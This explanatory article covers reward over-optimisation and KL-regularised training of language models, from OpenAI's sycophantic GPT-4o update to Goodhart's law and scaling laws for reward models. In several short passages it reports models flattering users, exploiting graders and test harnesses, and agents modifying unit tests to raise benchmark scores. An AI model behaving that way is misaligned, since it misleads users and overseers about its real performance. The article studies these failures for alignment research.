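# Over-optimising an imperfect objective, and how regularised and conservative policies protect against it

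## What is over-optimisation of an imperfect objective?

Over-optimisation occurs when a system keeps improving on a measurable target while doing worse at the purpose behind that target. AI developers can seldom write down what they want in a form that a computer can score, so they train the system on a measurable substitute. Some training on the substitute usually brings the system closer to what the developers wanted, but too much moves it further away even as the score keeps rising. One family of countermeasures limits how far training can move a system from behaviour that people already trust.

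In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert recounts that one user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and that the model called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

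OpenAI adjusts its models with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users can also favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how memory and fresh data were handled, which may have contributed.

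None of the quantitative tests caught the fault. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared datasets, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers did report that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It relied on the quantitative results over the testers' impressions, and later said that decision was wrong. The metrics in its A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so these tests partly repeated the measurement that had probably skewed the training.

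All this comes from OpenAI, which calls its diagnosis an early assessment. In *Lecture 9* of a course based on his textbook, Lambert says more strongly that the user-feedback signal overpowered the primary rewards. His intuition is that reinforcement learning always optimises whichever objective is easiest to improve. He may well be right, but OpenAI changed the mix of signals and then optimised against the new mix, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the damage came from hard optimisation and how much from a worse target.

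### The proxy and the true objective

The *true objective* is what the designers want a system to achieve, which they usually cannot measure directly. The *proxy* is the measurable objective that training optimises in its place. For GPT-4o, it was the weighted combination of reward signals. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy, with prompts as the situations and responses as the actions. The *reference policy* is the trusted policy from which training starts, and researchers measure later deviation from it. *Over-optimisation* means optimising the proxy past the point where the true objective stops improving and starts to fall.

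Economists call this general problem Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a pattern found in past data is likely to break down once policymakers use it for control. The best-known version of the law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997, as the trade journal *Central Banking* notes. In AI the pressure comes from the optimiser, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) states the law to match, saying that optimisation amplifies small differences between the goal people state and the goal they have.

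Over-optimisation is different from overfitting. A model overfits when it memorises its training examples, so its accuracy rises on those examples and drops on new ones. Accuracy is the right measure in that case, whereas a policy that over-optimises improves on an imperfect measure of the real goal, and does so on new prompts as well as old ones. Lambert gives two examples: verbose, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and repeated rare words that raise the score through a quirk of the scoring model. Testing on new prompts would expose overfitting, but it would not expose either of these habits if the same proxy did the scoring. Both problems can occur in one system, because a scoring model that has overfitted its training data is a poorer proxy.

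### How a policy learns from human comparisons

Much of the research on over-optimisation concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers begin with a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on examples of good responses. The fine-tuned model commonly serves as the reference policy. People then compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Lambert points out that these choices are already a proxy, and that developers rely on them because nobody can write human preferences down as a formula to optimise.

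A second network, the *reward model*, learns from the pairs to give every response a single number. The most common design, a Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability that people prefer response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A leads by one point, the chance that people prefer A is 73%, and if it leads by two points, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the network to assign high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of that probability, which is 0.31 when the preferred response leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, as Oakland University's *Reward Model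 Training Demo* points out. A reward of 7 can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with other rewards.

The last stage holds the reward model fixed and trains the policy against it. The language model generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm repeatedly shifts probability towards high-scoring responses. People judged the original pairs, but the scores in this stage come only from the reward model. Lambert summarises experiments in which researchers used a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true objective. The larger model's score rises at first, peaks and then falls, while the score from the proxy, the reward model used for training, keeps rising.

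For some tasks, a program that checks the answer can replace the reward model. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert considers these verifiable rewards much less prone to over-optimisation. But they are still proxies, and he also reports that models trained on them exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

To limit optimisation one needs a measure of how far the policy has travelled from its starting point. The usual choice is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler). For each response y, divide the policy's probability π(y) by the reference policy's probability π₀(y) and take the logarithm; then average these logarithms, weighting each by the policy's own probability:

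KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

Suppose a reference policy chooses between two actions, A and B, with equal probability, and training shifts it to 90% A and 10% B. The log ratio is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 for A and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 for B. The KL divergence from the reference policy is the average of these, weighted by the new probabilities: 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609, or about 0.37 nats. If the trained policy always chose A, the divergence would be log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The divergence depends heavily on how unlikely the favoured action was under the reference policy. If the reference policy had chosen A once in a thousand times, a policy that always chose A would have a divergence of log 1000, or about 6.9 nats. If the reference policy never chose A, giving A any probability would make the divergence infinite.

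The KL divergence, which practitioners often call "KL distance", is not a true distance because it depends on the order of the two policies. Swapping them in the example gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.37.

Trainers cannot compute this sum over every response a language model might write, so they estimate it. Lambert explains that they sample responses from the current policy, compute the log probability of each under that policy and under the reference policy, and average the difference.

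### The regularised objective and its solution

*Regularisation* is any term or constraint that keeps a policy close to the reference policy. The standard form in RLHF subtracts a KL penalty from the expected proxy reward, so that training seeks the policy π that maximises

E[r(y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E denotes the average over responses from π. The number β sets the strength of optimisation. A small β makes deviation expensive and keeps the policy near its start, while a very large β leaves almost pure maximisation of the proxy. Notation varies in the literature. Lambert places β in front of the KL term, as do Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, so their β is the reciprocal of the one above.

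The problem has an exact solution:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z

Each response's reference probability is multiplied by exp(β × reward), then divided by the total Z so that the probabilities add up to one. Lambert calls the result a "reward-tilted reference".

The proof starts by multiplying the objective by β, which does not change which policy maximises it. The two terms then combine into one average, that of log [π₀(y) exp(β r(y)) / π(y)]. The numerator equals Z × π\*(y), so the average equals log Z − KL(π ‖ π\*). Log Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best choice is π = π\*.

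In the example with two equally likely actions, suppose the proxy gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. With β = 2.2, exp(β) is about 9, so the odds of A to B become nine to one, which is the 90/10 policy from before. Its regularised score is 0.90 − 0.37/2.2 = 0.73. Always choosing A gets more reward but scores only 1 − 0.69/2.2 = 0.68 after the penalty, and staying at even odds scores 0.50. Raising β to 5 would push the probability of A above 99%.

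In this formula, a constant added to every reward cancels out, so the arbitrary zero point of a Bradley-Terry model does not affect the policy. A response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability, whatever its reward. The penalty restrains the policy without using any information about which rewards are wrong, so the exponential acts on the proxy's errors exactly as it acts on its correct rewards. If a flaw in the reward model adds three points to a response, then at β = 2.2 the odds of that response against an unaffected one grow by a factor of exp(6.6), more than 700.

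The first project to apply RLHF to language models, in 2019, set a target for the KL divergence and used a controller that raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below. Later projects mostly used a small constant β. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty as of 2026, but several recent recipes for training tool-using agents, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped it.

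### Best-of-n

*Best-of-n* also optimises against a proxy, but without training the policy. It draws n responses from the reference policy, scores each with the proxy and keeps the highest-scoring one. With n = 1 this is the reference policy, and raising n increases the optimisation pressure.

The KL divergence of best-of-n has a well-known formula:

log n − (n−1)/n

The formula follows from giving each response a rank u between 0 and 1, the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than it does. A single draw from the reference policy is equally likely to have any rank, so all n draws rank below u with probability uⁿ, and the best of them has density n uⁿ⁻¹ at rank u. The log ratio between best-of-n and the reference policy is therefore log n + (n−1) log u. Averaging this under best-of-n, where log u has mean −1/n, gives the formula. For n = 16 the divergence is 2.77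 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. For n = 1,000 it is 5.9 nats, so about sixty times as many samples give only about three times the divergence.

Researchers long treated this expression as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same bound. The derivation above treats ranks as continuous, which fails when individual responses have high probability. With two equally likely responses, best-of-16 returns the worse one with probability 1 in 65,536. Its true divergence is then 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.8. The true divergence never exceeds log 2 for any n, although the formula grows without limit.

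The gap is very small when every response is improbable. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ, which is less than 0.0005 nats for n = 16 and δ of one in a million. Long free-form answers will often meet that condition, but yes-or-no and multiple-choice answers do not, so a plot that uses the formula for best-of-n on such answers exaggerates how far the policy has moved.

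## Why does the true objective fall while the proxy keeps rising?

Optimising an imperfect proxy can go wrong in two ways. The first is disappointment, where the true objective improves, but by less than the designers expected from the proxy score. The second is decline, where further optimisation lowers the true objective. Only decline counts as over-optimisation. In both cases the gap between the proxy and the true objective can widen as optimisation continues, so designers cannot tell from its size which is happening.

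### The optimiser's curse

Suppose the true values of many options follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy score of each option is its true value plus an independent error from the same distribution. An optimiser picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 options. On average the winner scores about 4.6, but its true value is only about 2.3. Although the errors average zero across all the options, the winner's error is positive on average because a large positive error makes an option more likely to come top. True value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores here, so on average half of any score is error.

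Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer’s curse*, proved the general result that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. Their example, quoted in the forum entry *Optimizer’s curse*, has three options that are all worth zero and estimates with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average. With 30 such options, the average shortfall is about 2.

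Searching harder still raises the true value in the example with normal values and errors. The best of 10 options has an average true value of 1.1, the best of 1,000 has 2.3 and the best of a million has 3.4. The average true value stays a constant fraction of the score and never falls. The curse therefore explains why proxy scores overstate the gains from optimisation, but it explains a fall in true value only if the errors have a different distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), show that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true values, the very highest scores go with lower true values.

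*Embedded Agency* describes this kind of error as seemingly the easiest to overcome, because Bayes' rule corrects it. The correction replaces each score with the expected true value given that score, which in the example means halving it. This removes the disappointment, but the optimiser still picks the same option because halving every score doesn't change the ranking. The choice can change only when some scores are noisier than others. For example, an option that scores 4 with an error variance of 3 has an expected true value of 1. An option that scores 3 with an error variance of 0.5 is the better choice, because its expected true value is 2.

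### When the proxy leaves something out

As an example of decline, suppose an agent splits a budget of 10 between two goods, x and y. The designers value ln x + ln y, so each extra unit of a good is worth less to them than the one before. The proxy counts only x.

| x (the proxy) | y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
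| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

If the agent starts at x = 2, raising the proxy also helps the designers at first, because there is plenty of y and little x, so moving budget from y to x is worthwhile. At x = 5 the two goods are equally valuable at the margin, and from then on each extra unit of x adds less value than the lost y takes away. At x = 8 the designers are no better off than when they started, and beyond that point they would have done better not to use the agent. The true objective falls even without noise or bad luck, because the agent keeps raising the proxy by giving up y, which the designers wanted but did not count.

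*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) generalised this situation. In its model, people value every attribute of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. A resource constraint limits how much of everything there can be, and the agent keeps moving through the feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the agent could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

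The loss of true utility need not be large, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it becomes arbitrarily large under two conditions. The first is compactness, which requires that, for any level of true utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one attribute omitted from the proxy can fall far enough. Given compactness, for any level of true utility, there is a minimum for that attribute low enough that fully optimising the proxy leaves true utility at or below that level.

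Two changes to the budget example show why both conditions matter. If the true value were x + y, moving resources from y to x would never lower it, so compactness fails and loss is no longer guaranteed. Diminishing returns make the trade harmful, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accordingly give a sufficient condition in which the value of each attribute, relative to the resources it uses, shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. If the logarithms are restored but y cannot drop below 4, complete optimisation stops at x = 6 with a true value of 3.18, which is better than the starting point. If y can drop to 1, the true value ends at 2.20, which is worse.

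Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement quality, because diversity is hard to measure and well-being extremely hard. Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 and the other two at 7, for a true utility of 16. The best feasible state has all four at 5, for a true utility of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, maximising the proxy ends with revenue and engagement quality at about 7.1 and the other two at zero, for a true utility of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that true utility rose and then fell whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

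The theorem concerns the limit in which a fixed proxy is optimised completely, and it does not show how soon the decline begins. Many attributes also have floors that keep the loss finite, as in the recommendation example. The theorem's lesson for real systems is that a strong optimiser tends to reduce any attribute the designers forgot to include to its minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is to require the agent to hold every omitted attribute constant. A suitable proxy then rises only when true utility does, but somebody has to enforce the requirement for attributes that nobody listed. The second is for people to keep updating the proxy so that it covers whatever matters most at the moment. This works if the steps are small enough and the agent never wastes resources. If the agent might waste resources, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch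 it off at once.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law into four types, whose names are now standard. Only some of these types make the true objective fall.

*Regressional* Goodhart is another name for the optimiser's curse. It occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. The team will probably be better than one drafted at random, but not as good as you would predict from the players' heights. The result remains merely disappointing as long as extreme errors are rare enough.

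*Extremal* Goodhart does produce decline, because optimisation pushes the system into a range where the relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, as in the budget example beyond x = 5. In tests limited to x between 2 and 5, the proxy would always have risen and fallen with the true value. Repeated rare words that exploit a quirk in a reward model are a similar case, since ordinary responses hardly ever contain them. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the change can be sharp and appears only as the system scales up.

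In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it, so forcing the proxy up does nothing for the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favour length. Optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no better. This alone does not lower the true objective, and Gao and his co-authors would expect it to behave much like the regressional variant in their experiments. The true objective falls once the extra length does harm of its own, such as wasting the reader's time.

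*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when someone games the proxy deliberately. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings. Their ratings rose while they turned away the students they should have wanted most. A trained policy can also game the proxy. Gao and colleagues (2022) judged that the models in their experiments were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not extend to stronger ones. Later, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cited reports of agents that modified unit tests to improve their benchmark results.

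### Can a proxy be safe to optimise without limit?

If the true objective can fall while the proxy rises only when the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, designers might look for a proxy that never does this. Skalse and colleagues worked out how demanding that requirement is. They call a pair of rewards *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected value of one and lowers the expected value of the other, and *unhackable* otherwise.

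Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it alone, a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although it is worth half as much. Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences in value depends on how large they are. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

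Even the successful cases fail once the robot can act at random. Suppose the proxy leaves out the kitchen, and all three rooms have a true value of 1. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.9 has a proxy score of 0.9 and a true value of 0.9. Cleaning the kitchen for certain has a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can use any randomised policy, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true objective does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

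The argument is easiest to follow for an agent that can choose a policy at random at the start and then stick to it. If two rewards never disagree, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. By following the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise, the agent can achieve every value in between. Suppose a third policy is worth as much as the mixture with λ = 0.6 under the true objective, but only as much as the mixture with λ = 0.4 under the proxy. The mixture with λ = 0.5 is then worse than this policy under the true objective but better under the proxy, so the two rewards disagree. To avoid any such disagreement, the two values of λ must be equal for every policy, which means the two rewards rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion, with a different proof, for agents whose choices depend only on the current state.

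Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic, does not prevent hacking. Considering only a finite list of policies does help, because for any true objective and any finite list whose members do not all behave alike, there is an informative proxy that is unhackable even though it does not rank the policies exactly as the true objective does.

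The theorem requires a set of policies with some volume, meaning that the probability of every action can change slightly in any direction without leaving the set. A language model has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible responses, so the set of policies it can represent has no volume and the theorem does not strictly apply. Skalse and colleagues give examples of infinite sets without volume that allow unhackable pairs of reward functions, and of others that do not. This exception probably offers little protection in practice, because a pair is hackable if its two reward functions rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders.

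A more serious weakness is that the definition ignores how large a disagreement is, whether it does any harm, and whether training would ever come across it. As Skalse and colleagues point out, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, yet a policy that did so would have a low proxy score and a high true value, which makes the pair hackable. They also report that Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings, saw reward hacking in five. Where hacking does occur, it depends on the path that optimisation takes, which Karwowski and colleagues have analysed geometrically. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) counts a case as reward hacking only when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below that of a trusted base policy. In the budget example with a start at x = 2, hacking would then begin beyond x = 8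 rather than x = 5.

### Choosing from a very large set of outcomes

Marklund and colleagues ask how badly a proxy can fail, a separate question from hackability, which concerns whether it can fail at all. Their paper is purely theoretical and deals with objectives that reward outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them. It describes how the true objective can fall even without a trade-off between attributes.

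Suppose 90% of all policies lead to safe outcomes, mostly because an arbitrary policy achieves little, but only one in a thousand of the outcomes that a highly capable agent could bring about is safe. A proxy gives its top score to 90% of the safe outcomes and to only 1% of the unsafe ones. Unsafe outcomes are so numerous that they still make up about 92% of the top-scoring outcomes. An agent that picks a top-scoring outcome at random will therefore reach a safe one about 8% of the time, compared with 90% for an agent that picks a policy at random. The proxy is fairly accurate, and the harm comes from the agent's ability to reach outcomes that a less competent one would never produce.

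To define catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare two agents that know nothing about what people want. One also knows nothing about its environment. If it controls a humanoid robot, the robot will probably fall over and lie there. The other understands the environment thoroughly and maximises an arbitrary reward, which may mean rearranging the world beyond recognition. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set somewhere between the performance of these two agents. Their *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) replaces the first reference point with the value of deploying no agent, and the second with the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than no agent, but far better than events unrelated to human preferences. Marklund and colleagues object to the usual comparison with the optimum because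 it cannot separate imperfect performance from harmful performance. In the budget example, x = 6 is below the optimum but still better than the start.

Their main theorem gives the minimum information about the true reward that a proxy must contain if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × KL(threshold ‖ v)

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. The number v is the average true value obtained by optimising an arbitrary reward, plus half its standard deviation. The KL term compares two coins whose chances of heads are the threshold and v. With a threshold of 0.5 and v = 0.001, it comes to about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 4 million bits. A person's choice between two responses supplies at most one bit, so the proxy would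 need at least 4 million comparisons, which is a lot but feasible.

Marklund and colleagues arrive at a far larger requirement. For a coding agent, an outcome is the whole sequence of its future observations, which might take terabytes to specify. Designers would need to cover millions or billions of outcomes, because any given one is probably unattainable. But the KL term depends on how much information it takes to single out *some* safe outcome. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, this takes about ten bits, however long the outcome's full description is. Terabytes would be needed only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

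The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups with the same reward and p is the chance of reaching any outcome in a group. They argue that p need not be any higher in this version, but this assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If each outcome in a group of a million instead had its own independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent could reach the group 63% of the time, and the requirement in the example would drop from 4 million bits to about 6. Real environments presumably lie between these extremes, and the case for catastrophe depends heavily on where they lie.

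Another doubtful assumption is that the range of attainable outcomes carries no information about what people value. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* itself notes that humans need oxygen and live on a planet that has it, because they evolved there. Finally, both theorems concern a proxy fixed in advance, and Marklund and colleagues suggest that updating it while the agent operates could reduce the burden.

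They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, for the KL-regularised objective with the best uninformed policies as the reference. If these policies are not all equally good, then however little information the designers can convey, the agent can do better than the reference by optimising some proxy within that limit with some positive strength. But the proof chooses a convenient proxy, a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus independent normal noise, so its errors are of the kind in the optimiser's curse. The result does not guarantee an improvement when the proxy omits something important. For example, if the agent in the budget example starts at x = 6, even the slightest optimisation of the proxy lowers the true value.

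## How much optimisation can a learned reward model bear?

The theory explains why the true objective can fall, but designers also need to know how far they can optimise against a particular reward model before that happens. Measuring this with human raters is expensive, because the differences in quality are small and each level of optimisation tested takes many judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense in 2022 by using a *gold reward model*, a large reward model that stands in for the true objective.

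Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. The researchers used it to score pairs of responses to the same prompt and labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. Of the resulting 100,000 comparisons, they kept a tenth for testing and used the rest to train proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

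### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The square root is a natural choice because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change. Moving a 50/50 policy to 60/40 costs 0.02 nats, and moving it twice as far, to 70/30, costs 0.08. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

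reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the method and the proxy.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With illustrative coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats.

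| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 1.02 |

The gold score has a very flat peak. A hundred samples already give 94% of the best score, and a million still give more than 80%. The score would fall back to zero only at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples.

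Reinforcement learning leaves less margin for error. Its curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, whatever the coefficients. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the formula holds that far, training for about 2.7 times the ideal number of steps erases all the gains.

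The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the gold scores for n up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

Larger proxies tolerated more optimisation. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the size of the proxy, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to extremal Goodhart, since optimisation produces responses unlike those the proxy learned from. More data also helped, but they found no equally clean rule for its effect. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the proxy substantially, but repeating the same ones four times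 did not. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's.

### What KL divergence does and does not measure

Gao and colleagues left out the KL penalty in most of their reinforcement learning runs. When they added one, the policy settled closer to its starting point, but its gold score at any given KL divergence was the same as without the penalty. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold scores.

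This is weaker evidence against KL penalties than it may appear. A penalty that stops a policy near the peak is still useful, even if stopping the run by hand would work equally well. The researchers also warned that the result seemed sensitive to training settings. In the comments on Gao's forum post announcing the paper, one author explained that they had only observed that the curves overlapped, and were less confident in this result than in the others.

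Gao and colleagues also warned against using KL divergence to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially. A limit of 10 nats that suits best-of-n may therefore be far too strict for reinforcement learning. Plotting gold scores against proxy scores made the two methods look more alike, though reinforcement learning started with a wider gap between the two scores and reached a higher peak gold score.

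### How the limit depends on the amount of data

According to *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use.

Their model has a large pool of responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The reference policy chooses without knowing the rewards, while the optimised policy can use the comparisons. Its average gain then satisfies

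gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit from K follows from the solution of the regularised objective. For any positive number t, the proof of that solution implies that t times the gain is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of exp(t × (reward − mean)) under the reference policy. For normal rewards this logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). A policy that stays close to its reference can therefore gain only a limited amount, however good the data are. This also explains why the gold score rises roughly in proportion to d in the early part of Gao's curves.

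The limit from M follows from counting responses. The M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The data give no information about any other response, so its expected reward is the average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best suitable response in the data. On average, the best of N draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N), and a slightly more careful version of this argument gives the term with 1 + 2pM.

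Once K exceeds about log(pM), further divergence cannot raise the bound because the number of comparisons limits it. If K is smaller, extra comparisons are wasted. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise increasing K in step with log(pM). With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 8.7 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would add only 2.3 nats. For best-of-n, whose divergence is about log n − 1, an increase of 2.3 nats corresponds to drawing ten times as many samples.

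We can't treat 8.7 nats as a safe setting, because nobody knows p for a real reward model, since p is a crude stand-in for how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another. The gain that Aouad and colleagues can guarantee is also smaller than the upper bound. They obtain this gain by comparing every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses, and it depends on log(p√(2M)), which is only 2.0 nats in the example. The upper and lower bounds come within a factor of √2 of each other only when the data and the budget are very large.

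The theory also doesn't account for the decline in gold reward. Its proxy is the expected gold reward given the data, so optimising it harder can never lower the expected gold reward. In this model, divergence beyond the budget brings no gain but does no harm. Gold reward declines only if the proxy scores unfamiliar responses wrongly, as trained networks do.

In their experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The researchers optimised against each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt. They used best-of-n and exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled responses according to the formula for the regularised optimum. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score reached at any amount of optimisation.

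For the smallest proxy with best-of-n, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The returns on data therefore diminish fast. A line in log M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M) did. The two are hard to tell apart because √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 as M goes from 600 to 300,000. However, √(log M) fitted better in tests on the larger proxies with noise-free labels.

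The fits concern the height of the peak. The researchers found each peak by looking at the gold scores, so the fits do not test the advice about choosing K in advance. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with actual policy training to future work.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Some methods train the policy on comparisons directly and skip the reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It takes the formula for π\*, the solution of the regularised objective, and solves it for the reward:

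r(y) = (1/β) log [π\*(y) / π₀(y)] + a constant

Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula removes the constant, because the formula depends only on differences between rewards. The resulting prediction of human choices depends only on the policy and the reference policy, so developers can fit the policy to the comparisons as they would fit a reward model.

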